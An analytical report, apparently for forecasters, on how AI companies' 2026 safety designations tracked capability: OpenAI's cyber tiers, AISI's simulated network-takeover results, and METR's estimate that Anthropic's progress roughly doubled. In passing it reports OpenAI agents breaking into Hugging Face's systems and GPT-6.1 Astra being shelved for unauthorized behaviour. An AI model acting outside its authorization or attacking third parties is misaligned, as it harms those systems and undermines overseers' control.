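"The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first looking around to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

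A month later, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, and it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference this large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. The later version also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it, so the improvement was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

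Neither simulation has active defenders or penalizes a model for setting off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell from them whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, which is the capability OpenAI's Critical tier covers. The two series therefore measure overlapping but slightly different things.

### Which moved first, and which showed the size of the step

OpenAI predicted in November that it would cross the High threshold and announced the crossing on 5 February, about three months before AISI published its 4.7-month estimate. OpenAI based its prediction on rising test scores, so a trend inside the company gave early notice of the designation.

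Public measurements showed the jump after February before OpenAI's warning did. AISI's May post appeared 86 days before OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical. The post showed that the best cyber models were already well above the line, though those models came from Anthropic and from OpenAI's previous generation. OpenAI's August warning concerned one model, Astra, and came before anyone else's. It preceded Astra's release by 27 days, when METR was typically taking about a month after a release to add a time horizon. This early warning is the strongest argument from this period for watching designations.

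The date of the Critical designation is less informative, because OpenAI controlled it and had reason to settle its safeguards first, since the framework ties a halt in development to that tier. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, under new security requirements, and declared Astra Critical four days later. It says it needed the interval for further tests, which is plausible given how long the browser and operating-system work must have taken to check. By the time of the designation, the halt, its most expensive consequence, was also mostly over.

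Neither series measured the size of the step well. "High" covered models ranging from GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved no multi-stage scenario, to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved six of ten at least once. AISI had too few long tasks to measure the time horizon well. The best estimate came from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a version of Epoch's index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but forecasters can still use it, and there is no equivalent estimate for "Critical".

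### Similar ability, different labels

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, but only the OpenAI model carried a cyber designation. AISI tested both on "The Last Ones", and Opus 4.6 performed best of any model before Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.3-Codex did no better.

Epoch checked with Irregular that different companies' scores on CyScenarioBench are comparable, which allows a comparison over a longer period. Sol's figure below is calculated from OpenAI's statement that Astra's average was 32 points higher.

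| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | Treated it as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Assessed it as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% | Limited access to chosen partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Declared it Critical |

The test has only ten challenges, so 27% and 29% are practically the same result. OpenAI put Sol in its second-highest tier. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and started Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million, to help others use the model to secure their software.

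The policies partly explain this. Anthropic seems to have had no cyber tier to announce, since the thresholds behind its designations concerned biological weapons and AI research. It responded to the cyber risk by restricting who could use the model, so a forecaster waiting for a new safety level would have missed the most important cyber event of the spring.

Google's staff may decide that a model past an alert threshold is still short of the Critical Capability Level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in much the same position, after the model had passed the warning tests and the company could not rule out the tier. Google reported a score of zero on CyScenarioBench for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's. Under these rules, two companies with identical evidence could make opposite-sounding announcements without either breaking its policy, so counting designations is a poor guide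 to which company is ahead.

### What reporters made of the two series

In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model "that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted him alongside the company's statement that it had no "definitive evidence" the model could fully automate attacks, then explained that OpenAI believed the model was capable enough to meet the threshold. Altman's post implies this, but OpenAI avoided saying so in the system card. The reporter's reading is understandable, because Altman didn't mention that the designation was precautionary.

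Coverage of the Critical designation was mostly accurate and drew mostly on OpenAI's own account. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) follows OpenAI's plain-language explanation almost phrase by phrase, with attribution, so its readers learn the easier version of the threshold that OpenAI supplied. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had declared a critical capability and claimed in the same announcement that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The mistake is easy to make because the tier's name sounds like a level of danger, but it reverses what the company said about the released product.

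Reporters also made mistakes, though smaller ones, in covering AISI's results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the attack results correctly but credits METR with the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's data. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, uses the institute's old name and puts quotation marks around a word that does not appear in AISI's post. The Decoder and Shah's (2026) general-audience article, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, both reported the later checkpoint's results correctly.

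Readers can picture "six of ten attempts at a 32-step attack", and the phrase keeps its meaning when repeated. The doubling time is harder to report accurately because it depends on an 80% success level, a token limit and a task suite that had nearly run out of hard tasks, and few of those conditions fit in a news story. A journalist with room for one number would do best to report the attack result and add that nobody was defending the network.

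### Whether the label is an advertisement

Calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its launch post on Astra's safety, opens by describing "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and the next sentence announces the Critical level. Campus Technology combined these claims in its opening sentence, so the safety finding reached readers as part of the sales description. A precautionary designation is especially easy to suspect because it requires no proof that the model can do the dangerous thing. Restricting access can also help sell a model. OpenAI offers Astra's full cyber abilities to testers first and then to defenders through its Daybreak programme, which makes them something to apply for.

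Some people made the same charge against Anthropic over Mythos Preview, which had no tier attached. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

The case against the advertising theory is that the labels lead OpenAI to restrict its products in ways a marketing department would not choose. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it began sending suspicious requests to the older, weaker GPT-5.2, so customers who paid for the new model sometimes didn't get it. For Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release, limited advanced cyber work to a small group, and added monitoring that it says uses significant computing power. It warned that the monitoring might halt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

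The designation's effect on OpenAI is harder to isolate than it looks, though. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident, and OpenAI would probably have tightened security however it had classified Astra. The designation made news for a month, but the time from "cannot rule out" to release was only 27 days, about a fifth of AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

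OpenAI also passed up labels that would have attracted attention. It assessed Sol as High rather than Critical. The Astra system card rates Astra below High in AI self-improvement, although the model fixed 78% of a set of real research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days. To investors, at least, a headline about a model starting to improve itself would be more valuable than one about browser flaws. But a High rating in self-improvement would also bring stricter security obligations and probably more attention from governments, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for its restraint.

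Motive matters to a forecaster mainly because it makes a designation without the capability more likely, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Outside tests address this problem. Irregular's results for Astra point the same way as OpenAI's, although OpenAI published them in its own system card. For Mythos Preview, Epoch gathered the public evidence and found that both sides were partly right. Some early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint, and others used nearly saturated tests. On newer tests, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks.

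The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but the partners had also begun spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, ran Mythos Preview on their code, and it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than their existing tools.

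## Anthropic's automated-research threshold, February to November 2026

Anthropic's automated-research threshold describes how fast the company's models are improving, whereas OpenAI's Critical tier describes what a model can do. Because a capability trend decides whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, reaching it should add no information beyond the trend itself. Yet Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" in August 2026 to a declaration in November that it had met the threshold, even though the central estimate of its speed-up was a little under two both times.

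### A tier defined by a rate

The current wording took effect in July 2026. For the threshold to be met, as Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as at baseline, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

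The baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research. Using the fastest rate makes the threshold harder to reach, so a company can't meet it just by recovering from a slow spell. If a company's models gained 10, 15 and 12 index points in three successive years before AI began to help, twice the average would be about 25 points, but twice the fastest year would be 30.

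The baseline is also a fixed past period. If Anthropic compared each year with the one before, a steady doubled pace would stop counting as an acceleration after twelve months. But someone has to decide when AI began to contribute "much", which is hard to date because researchers adopted AI tools gradually.

The attribution condition excludes a speed-up that comes only from Anthropic buying more chips. A company's budget limits how long it can keep doing that. But when AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and can speed up research further, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

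Anthropic's February argument was about whether a model could fully automate research. METR objected that substantial acceleration could come before full automation. The July wording covers that case, because Anthropic can reach the threshold even if people remain in charge of every project.

### The case for low risk, February to August

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skill, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary.

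METR published its review in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

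METR agreed because, in the months after Opus 4.6's release, its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. An absence of reports means little until people have had time to make them, so this kind of evidence always arrives late. METR advised Anthropic to publish more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the effect they are used to predict.

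In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a figure Anthropic had published to estimate how much coding agents increase its researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. All the economic models he tried gave that result, provided that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. That is a strong assumption, because a model that uses more lines to do the same job inflates the count. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate also covers only researchers' output, which can rise a great deal without the models improving at the same rate.

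Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated and its argument had to rely more on the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

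METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

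Both statements were true, and METR was right about which was more useful. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Readers of the public version could reasonably have thought the estimate was as low as 1.2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low.

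### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its main assessment on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had requested. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes, so its evidence on them comes from Anthropic's records and staff.

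Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main evidence that METR could publish is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Brinsa, METR dated each model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so that it could compare unreleased models with released ones. From October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary, that Anthropic appears to have progressed as much on benchmarks in a year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

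METR's estimate is higher than the factor of about 1.7 given in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Together, these models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

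### How firm the factor of 1.9 is

An acceleration factor is a ratio of two slopes. Suppose a company gained 12 index points a year until October 2025 and 22.8 points in the year after. Its acceleration factor would be 1.9. The arbitrary size of an index point does not affect the ratio, because counting in half-points would double both slopes.

Stretching only part of the scale does change the ratio. The measured gap between the strongest models depends on how the analyst assumes difficulty is distributed among the tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer in difficulty than the analyst assumed, recent gains are smaller. Reducing the invented company's last year of gains by a quarter, to 17.1 points, lowers the ratio to 1.4.

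METR tried several such assumptions, and the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out both this variation and the choice of which models to include. When METR added other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for that fall, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its real speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure need not count against it. Epoch's index, which ranks all developers' public models together, kept rising at about 15 points a year over the same period. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace without the public frontier moving faster,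 particularly if its best models were not released.

The baseline is also weak. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate, but METR's comparison uses the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6, well below the threshold.

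There are also reasons to think that 1.9 is too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the opening of METR's assessment, includes METR's list of them: some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could speed up progress more, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. On the other side, AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, while the policy's threshold concerns overall capabilities, and models still did badly on open-ended work in METR's November tests.

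### Who or what caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but it found the other causes harder to separate. One researcher said colleagues used to leave ideas untested because coding each one could take two days, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

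METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. Staff said the research relied mainly on AI assistance, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Readers can't check the 80% guess. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Outsiders can examine the AECI result, which bears on the doubling, but must take the evidence on attribution almost entirely on trust. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

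Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, calling the details commercially sensitive and saying that publishing them would give others a roadmap for going faster. The argument is reasonable, because anyone doing AI research could use a list of what makes it faster. But it applies most strongly to the evidence that matters most for this threshold, and it will apply again whenever Anthropic reports on its pace.

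A newer arrangement gives METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that from October, six METR employees had equipment, office space and access to internal systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in limited areas such as customer data and some details of model architecture. The November assessment came from an earlier, separate project, so its heavy redactions do not show how much METR can publish under the new terms.

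### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but Cotra shows how a factor of 12 for people and a factor of 2 for models can both be true.

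She starts from effective compute, a measure of overall capability that multiplies training compute by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up:

*g* = *m* + *c*

where *g* is the growth rate of effective compute, *m* that of the efficiency gains and *c* that of training compute. If *g* doubles while *c* stays the same, the new *m* must equal 2*m* + *c*. Where the two parts used to grow equally fast, *m* has to triple. Where the efficiency gains used to grow twice as fast as compute, *m* has to rise 2.5 times. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

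Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas run out sooner when people find them faster, so the required increase grows over time. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed, which is close to the staff's figure, but calls the estimate "very uncertain".

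The agreement is weaker support than it looks, partly because the answer depends on counting labour and compute equally. To triple the rate of discovery, labour would have to rise about fivefold if it had 70% of the weight and compute had 30%, but about 39-fold if the weights were reversed. The staff's figure is also a self-report of the sort METR had criticised in May.

The calculation still explains why reaching Anthropic's threshold requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Cotra's model, doubling researchers' speed increases discoveries by about 40% and overall progress by less. Kwa's estimate that productivity had more than doubled, published four months before METR's assessment, therefore did not show that Anthropic had reached its threshold.

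### The chance that the factor was two

METR's interval allows a rough estimate of the probability that Anthropic's speed-up was really two or more. Treat the factor as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of 1.9. The natural logarithms of 1.9, 2 and 2.8 are 0.642, 0.693 and 1.030. In a bell curve, the upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so

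standard deviation = (1.030 − 0.642) / 1.96 = 0.198

distance from 1.9 to 2 = (0.693 − 0.642) / 0.198 = 0.26 standard deviations

The probability of being at least that far above the centre is about 0.4, or 0.37 using the full width of the interval instead of its upper half. These rough estimates assume METR's benchmark interval is accurate and ignore the attribution condition. They also leave out the evidence Anthropic redacted, which METR used in judging the factor to be around two.

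The same spread can be applied to the other published estimates, although they come from different data and the spread is only borrowed.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Rough chance of 2 or more | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation for the July models | 1.97 | 47% | August: "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 | 21% | |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 | 40% | Same week: "may imminently meet" |
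| The same assessment, five days later | 1.9 | 40% | 10 November: threshold met |

The card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. That lower bound is consistent with every estimate in the table.

Anthropic's position crossed the threshold while the estimate fell from 1.97 to 1.9. The chance of a true doubling was close to even in July and a little lower in November. The estimates give no sign that Anthropic sped up sharply in the autumn, though they are too imprecise to rule it out. Someone who followed only the designations would have concluded that there was a sharp speedup.

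The attribution condition lowers the probability if it is read strictly, to mean that AI alone must double the pace. If 80% of the extra pace comes from AI, a total factor of 1.9 includes a factor of only 1.72 from AI. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to account for a doubling, and the same method gives that a probability of about 0.2. A looser reading requires only a total factor of two and a plausible case that AI is the main cause, and METR's guess of 80% would satisfy the second requirement.

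On 6 November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on METR's figure of "around twice" and its view that AI was the main cause. The threshold's wording supports her conclusion, because "plausibly attributable" is a weak requirement and "observe or expect" allows a company to count progress it has not yet measured. But Anthropic would still not have crossed a threshold based on the index's central estimate.

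### How the figures reached the public

METR's finding was about how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks. ETV Bharat opened its report by describing Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year before, which readers could take to mean that a model takes half as long to build. Infobae reported the staff's estimate as up to 12 times, but 12 was the average, so its version understated the claim.

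Patrick Wood, who wrote the note introducing the German reprint of METR's assessment, keeps a personal "AI capability multiplier." After reading the assessment, he shortened the multiplier's assumed doubling time from 3.1 months to three, and mentioned that the assessment uses the word "acceleration" 153 times. METR, however, had reported a change in one company's growth rate and gave no doubling time for AI in general.

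Even so, a factor of two is easier to convey than most of the figures forecasters use, because "two years of progress in one" needs no explanation of probability levels or test suites. Readers still need to know which two years are meant and how METR measured the progress, and much of the uncertainty comes from that measurement.

### Met by expectation

In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including an assessment against its policy. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in the filing that Zinner quotes,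 it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

Anthropic gave different answers on 9 and 10 November about whether it had reached the threshold, but the two statements don't necessarily conflict. On the first day it assessed a single model, and on the second it assessed the company's pace. Its strongest models were unreleased, so the newest public one was a poor guide to what its researchers were using.

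McCandlish, who makes the final determination with the chief executive, described the speed-up as hard to quantify five days before the company's declaration. His remark is consistent with the declaration if the declaration rests on expected progress, because someone can be unsure whether the current factor is 1.7 or 2.1 and still be fairly sure that it will soon be above two.

Where the statement was published also affects how to read it. Anthropic planned to list its shares later in November, in what NDTV says could be the largest initial public offering ever. Companies can be sued for omitting important risks from documents for investors, so lawyers would favour disclosing a threshold that the company might soon meet. Investors might also welcome news that Anthropic's research had sped up. Both incentives would make a declaration more likely at any given level of evidence, and both were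 weaker in August, when the company published its Risk Report with the more cautious wording.

Anthropic has also acknowledged that its evidence comes from lagging indicators, a phrase that Zinner took as a title. Some of the lag is unavoidable in a tier defined by a rate. Suppose that a company's pace doubles overnight, and that the company measures progress over the previous twelve months. After *n* months, that window contains *n* months at the new pace and 12 − *n* at the old one, so the measured factor is

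1 + *n*/12

If the company measured its pace over a twelve-month window, a sudden doubling would show up as 1.5 times the old pace after six months, 1.75 times after nine months, and the full doubling only after a year. If Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled in October 2025, such a window would have shown this in October 2026, shortly before the declaration.

Fitting a separate slope from the date of the break, as METR did, avoids the dilution but needs several models after the break, because one or two strong models could reflect either a new pace or a single jump. METR became more confident in a lasting change only because of the unreleased models whose training ended between July and October.

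The word "expect" is meant to shorten this delay by letting a company that foresees a doubling declare the tier reached and strengthen its safeguards before the data are complete. Anthropic could in principle have done so in August, when its private estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. But it announced that it had not reached a factor of two, and did not use the "expect" wording until November.

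The declaration came 118 days after 15 July, the date of the models that METR thinks may already have crossed the threshold. At the pace in METR's November update, the time horizon doubles in about 110 days. The declaration also came 13 months after the break in the AECI trend and five days after METR published its estimate, so for a forecaster who had read METR's assessment, the designation lagged the trend.

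The declaration was forward-looking in one respect, because Anthropic based it partly on models that nobody outside the company had seen. That may be the most valuable information in the declaration, and it is the hardest to check. If Anthropic never releases those models, as it has no plans to release Model 2, outsiders may never learn whether its expectation was right.

Even this part was not entirely new. Anthropic had shown METR its forecasts of a future model's results, and METR had already reported finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's declaration supports the same conclusion, but comes from people who had seen much of the same evidence.

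## Models held back from the public, April to November 2026

Anthropic based its November declaration partly on unreleased models, which most public trends leave out. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly restricted, delayed or shelved models for safety reasons. Some of these decisions hid progress, because outsiders could not fully test a model the company already had. Others slowed progress, because the company postponed training or withheld a tool its researchers would have used. Both kinds of decision can flatten a public trend line, but only slower progress inside the companies is a reason to expect advanced AI later.

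| Date | Decision | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners | Judgment about cyber risk | Hides progress |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with sensitive requests sent to a weaker model | ASL-3 for biology, separate judgments for other topics | Hides part of the model's ability |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical tier | Slows progress |
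| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Slows progress |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and limits its advanced cyber functions | Critical tier | Hides cyber ability |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour | Hides progress |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a hold on general release of some frontier models | Weak protection against misuse | Hides progress |
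| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has moved its next pretraining run from November to January | Higher standard for security and alignment | Slows progress |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research | Concern about AI improving itself | Slows progress |

Only OpenAI's two decisions about Astra were based mainly on a safety tier. A forecaster who tracked only tier designations would have missed most of the events that changed the public data.

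### Restricted and shelved models

Anthropic had Mythos well before it announced the model. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. At the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon doubles about every four months, so by June the models on general sale may have been a full doubling behind Mythos.

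The gap was smaller in series run by organizations with access to the model. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April and METR added a time horizon for it in May, while Epoch's index still had no official score for it. Which public series include a model in limited release therefore depends on whom the company gives access.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with some of its abilities restricted. Mint reports that when a user raises a topic such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, Fable shows a notice and passes the conversation to an earlier, less capable Claude model. Anthropic also deliberately made Fable's answers about advanced AI development less useful. The biological restriction comes from the ASL-3 standard, and the cybersecurity restriction comes from a separate judgment.

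These safeguards can distort benchmark scores. If a question triggers the switch, the weaker model answers it. Testers can drop such questions, as the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard did with nine tasks in November, but it's much harder to correct for answers that Anthropic has degraded. Public tests of AI research skill may therefore understate what Anthropic's staff can do with the same model, which matters most for forecasting an acceleration.

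OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra affected a narrower set of data. Because of the limits, outside testers' cyber scores for the public version are a lower bound on the model's cyber ability, but its scores on general tests are unaffected.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. That judgment concerns whether the model stays within its instructions, whereas the Critical tier concerns what a model can do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its public series has no data point for GPT-6.1. The missing point barely changes a fitted trend line if the model was close to the trend, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was.

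Holding a model back can also affect the real pace of AI progress a little. The company loses revenue that could pay for computing power, but it doesn't have to use computing power to serve the model to customers. Neither company has published enough to show which effect is larger.

### How a delay bends a trend line

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not change the slope of a public trend. It only moves the line to the right. A changing delay does alter the slope. If a company's internal scores rise by *r* points a month, and the delay grows by *k* months each month, then

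public pace = *r*(1 − *k*)

Suppose a company's models improve by 2 points every month. In one year, its release delay grows from zero to four months, so the public sees 16 points of progress instead of 24. The next year, the delay falls back to zero and the public sees 32 points. Public progress doubled from one year to the next, although the company's own rate of progress stayed the same.

Mixing release dates with internal availability dates produces a similar error. Suppose another company gains 12 points a year and always releases a model three months after its staff get it. If an analyst dates last year's model by its release and this year's unreleased model by the day staff got it, the two models appear nine months apart instead of a year. The pace then appears to be 16 points a year, a third faster than it really is. METR avoided this error in its assessment of Anthropic by using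 the internal availability date for every model.

### The trend with and without Models 2, 3 and 4

Observers disagreed in 2026 about whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, partly because they used different sets of models. In the spring, it was reasonable to see Mythos Preview as a one-time jump. Anthropic calculated that its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on AECI, its internal index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was only 1 point above it.

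Todd listed several explanations for the jump other than a lasting change. It might have been a fluke, since one model hardly moves the best-fitting line. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have caught up. Or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which Todd thought possible because Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A company cannot repeat such an increase with every model, so this would have brought forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

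Opus 4.7's place near the old line is only weak evidence for these explanations, because Anthropic was holding back a more capable model, Mythos Preview, at the time. Opus 4.7's score reflects what Anthropic chose to sell, so it is a poor guide to how fast the best models were improving.

Only later models could distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace of improvement. Suppose a company had been improving by 1 point a month, and its new model is 6 points above that trend. Either the company made a single jump of 6 points, or its pace doubled six months earlier. After another six months, its best model would still be 6 points above the old trend in the first case and 12 points above it in the second.

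METR got these later points from Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. thezvi thinks the points rule out the single jump. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when the companies' internal models are included. Wildeford adds that companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an outside user, so they can get much more out of the same model.

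Wildeford's "only" is a little too strong, since the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9. They mainly showed that the change had lasted.

Sceptics can still point to the low end of METR's range, a factor of 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. According to The Indian Express, METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". thezvi wants Congress to ask for the full report and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

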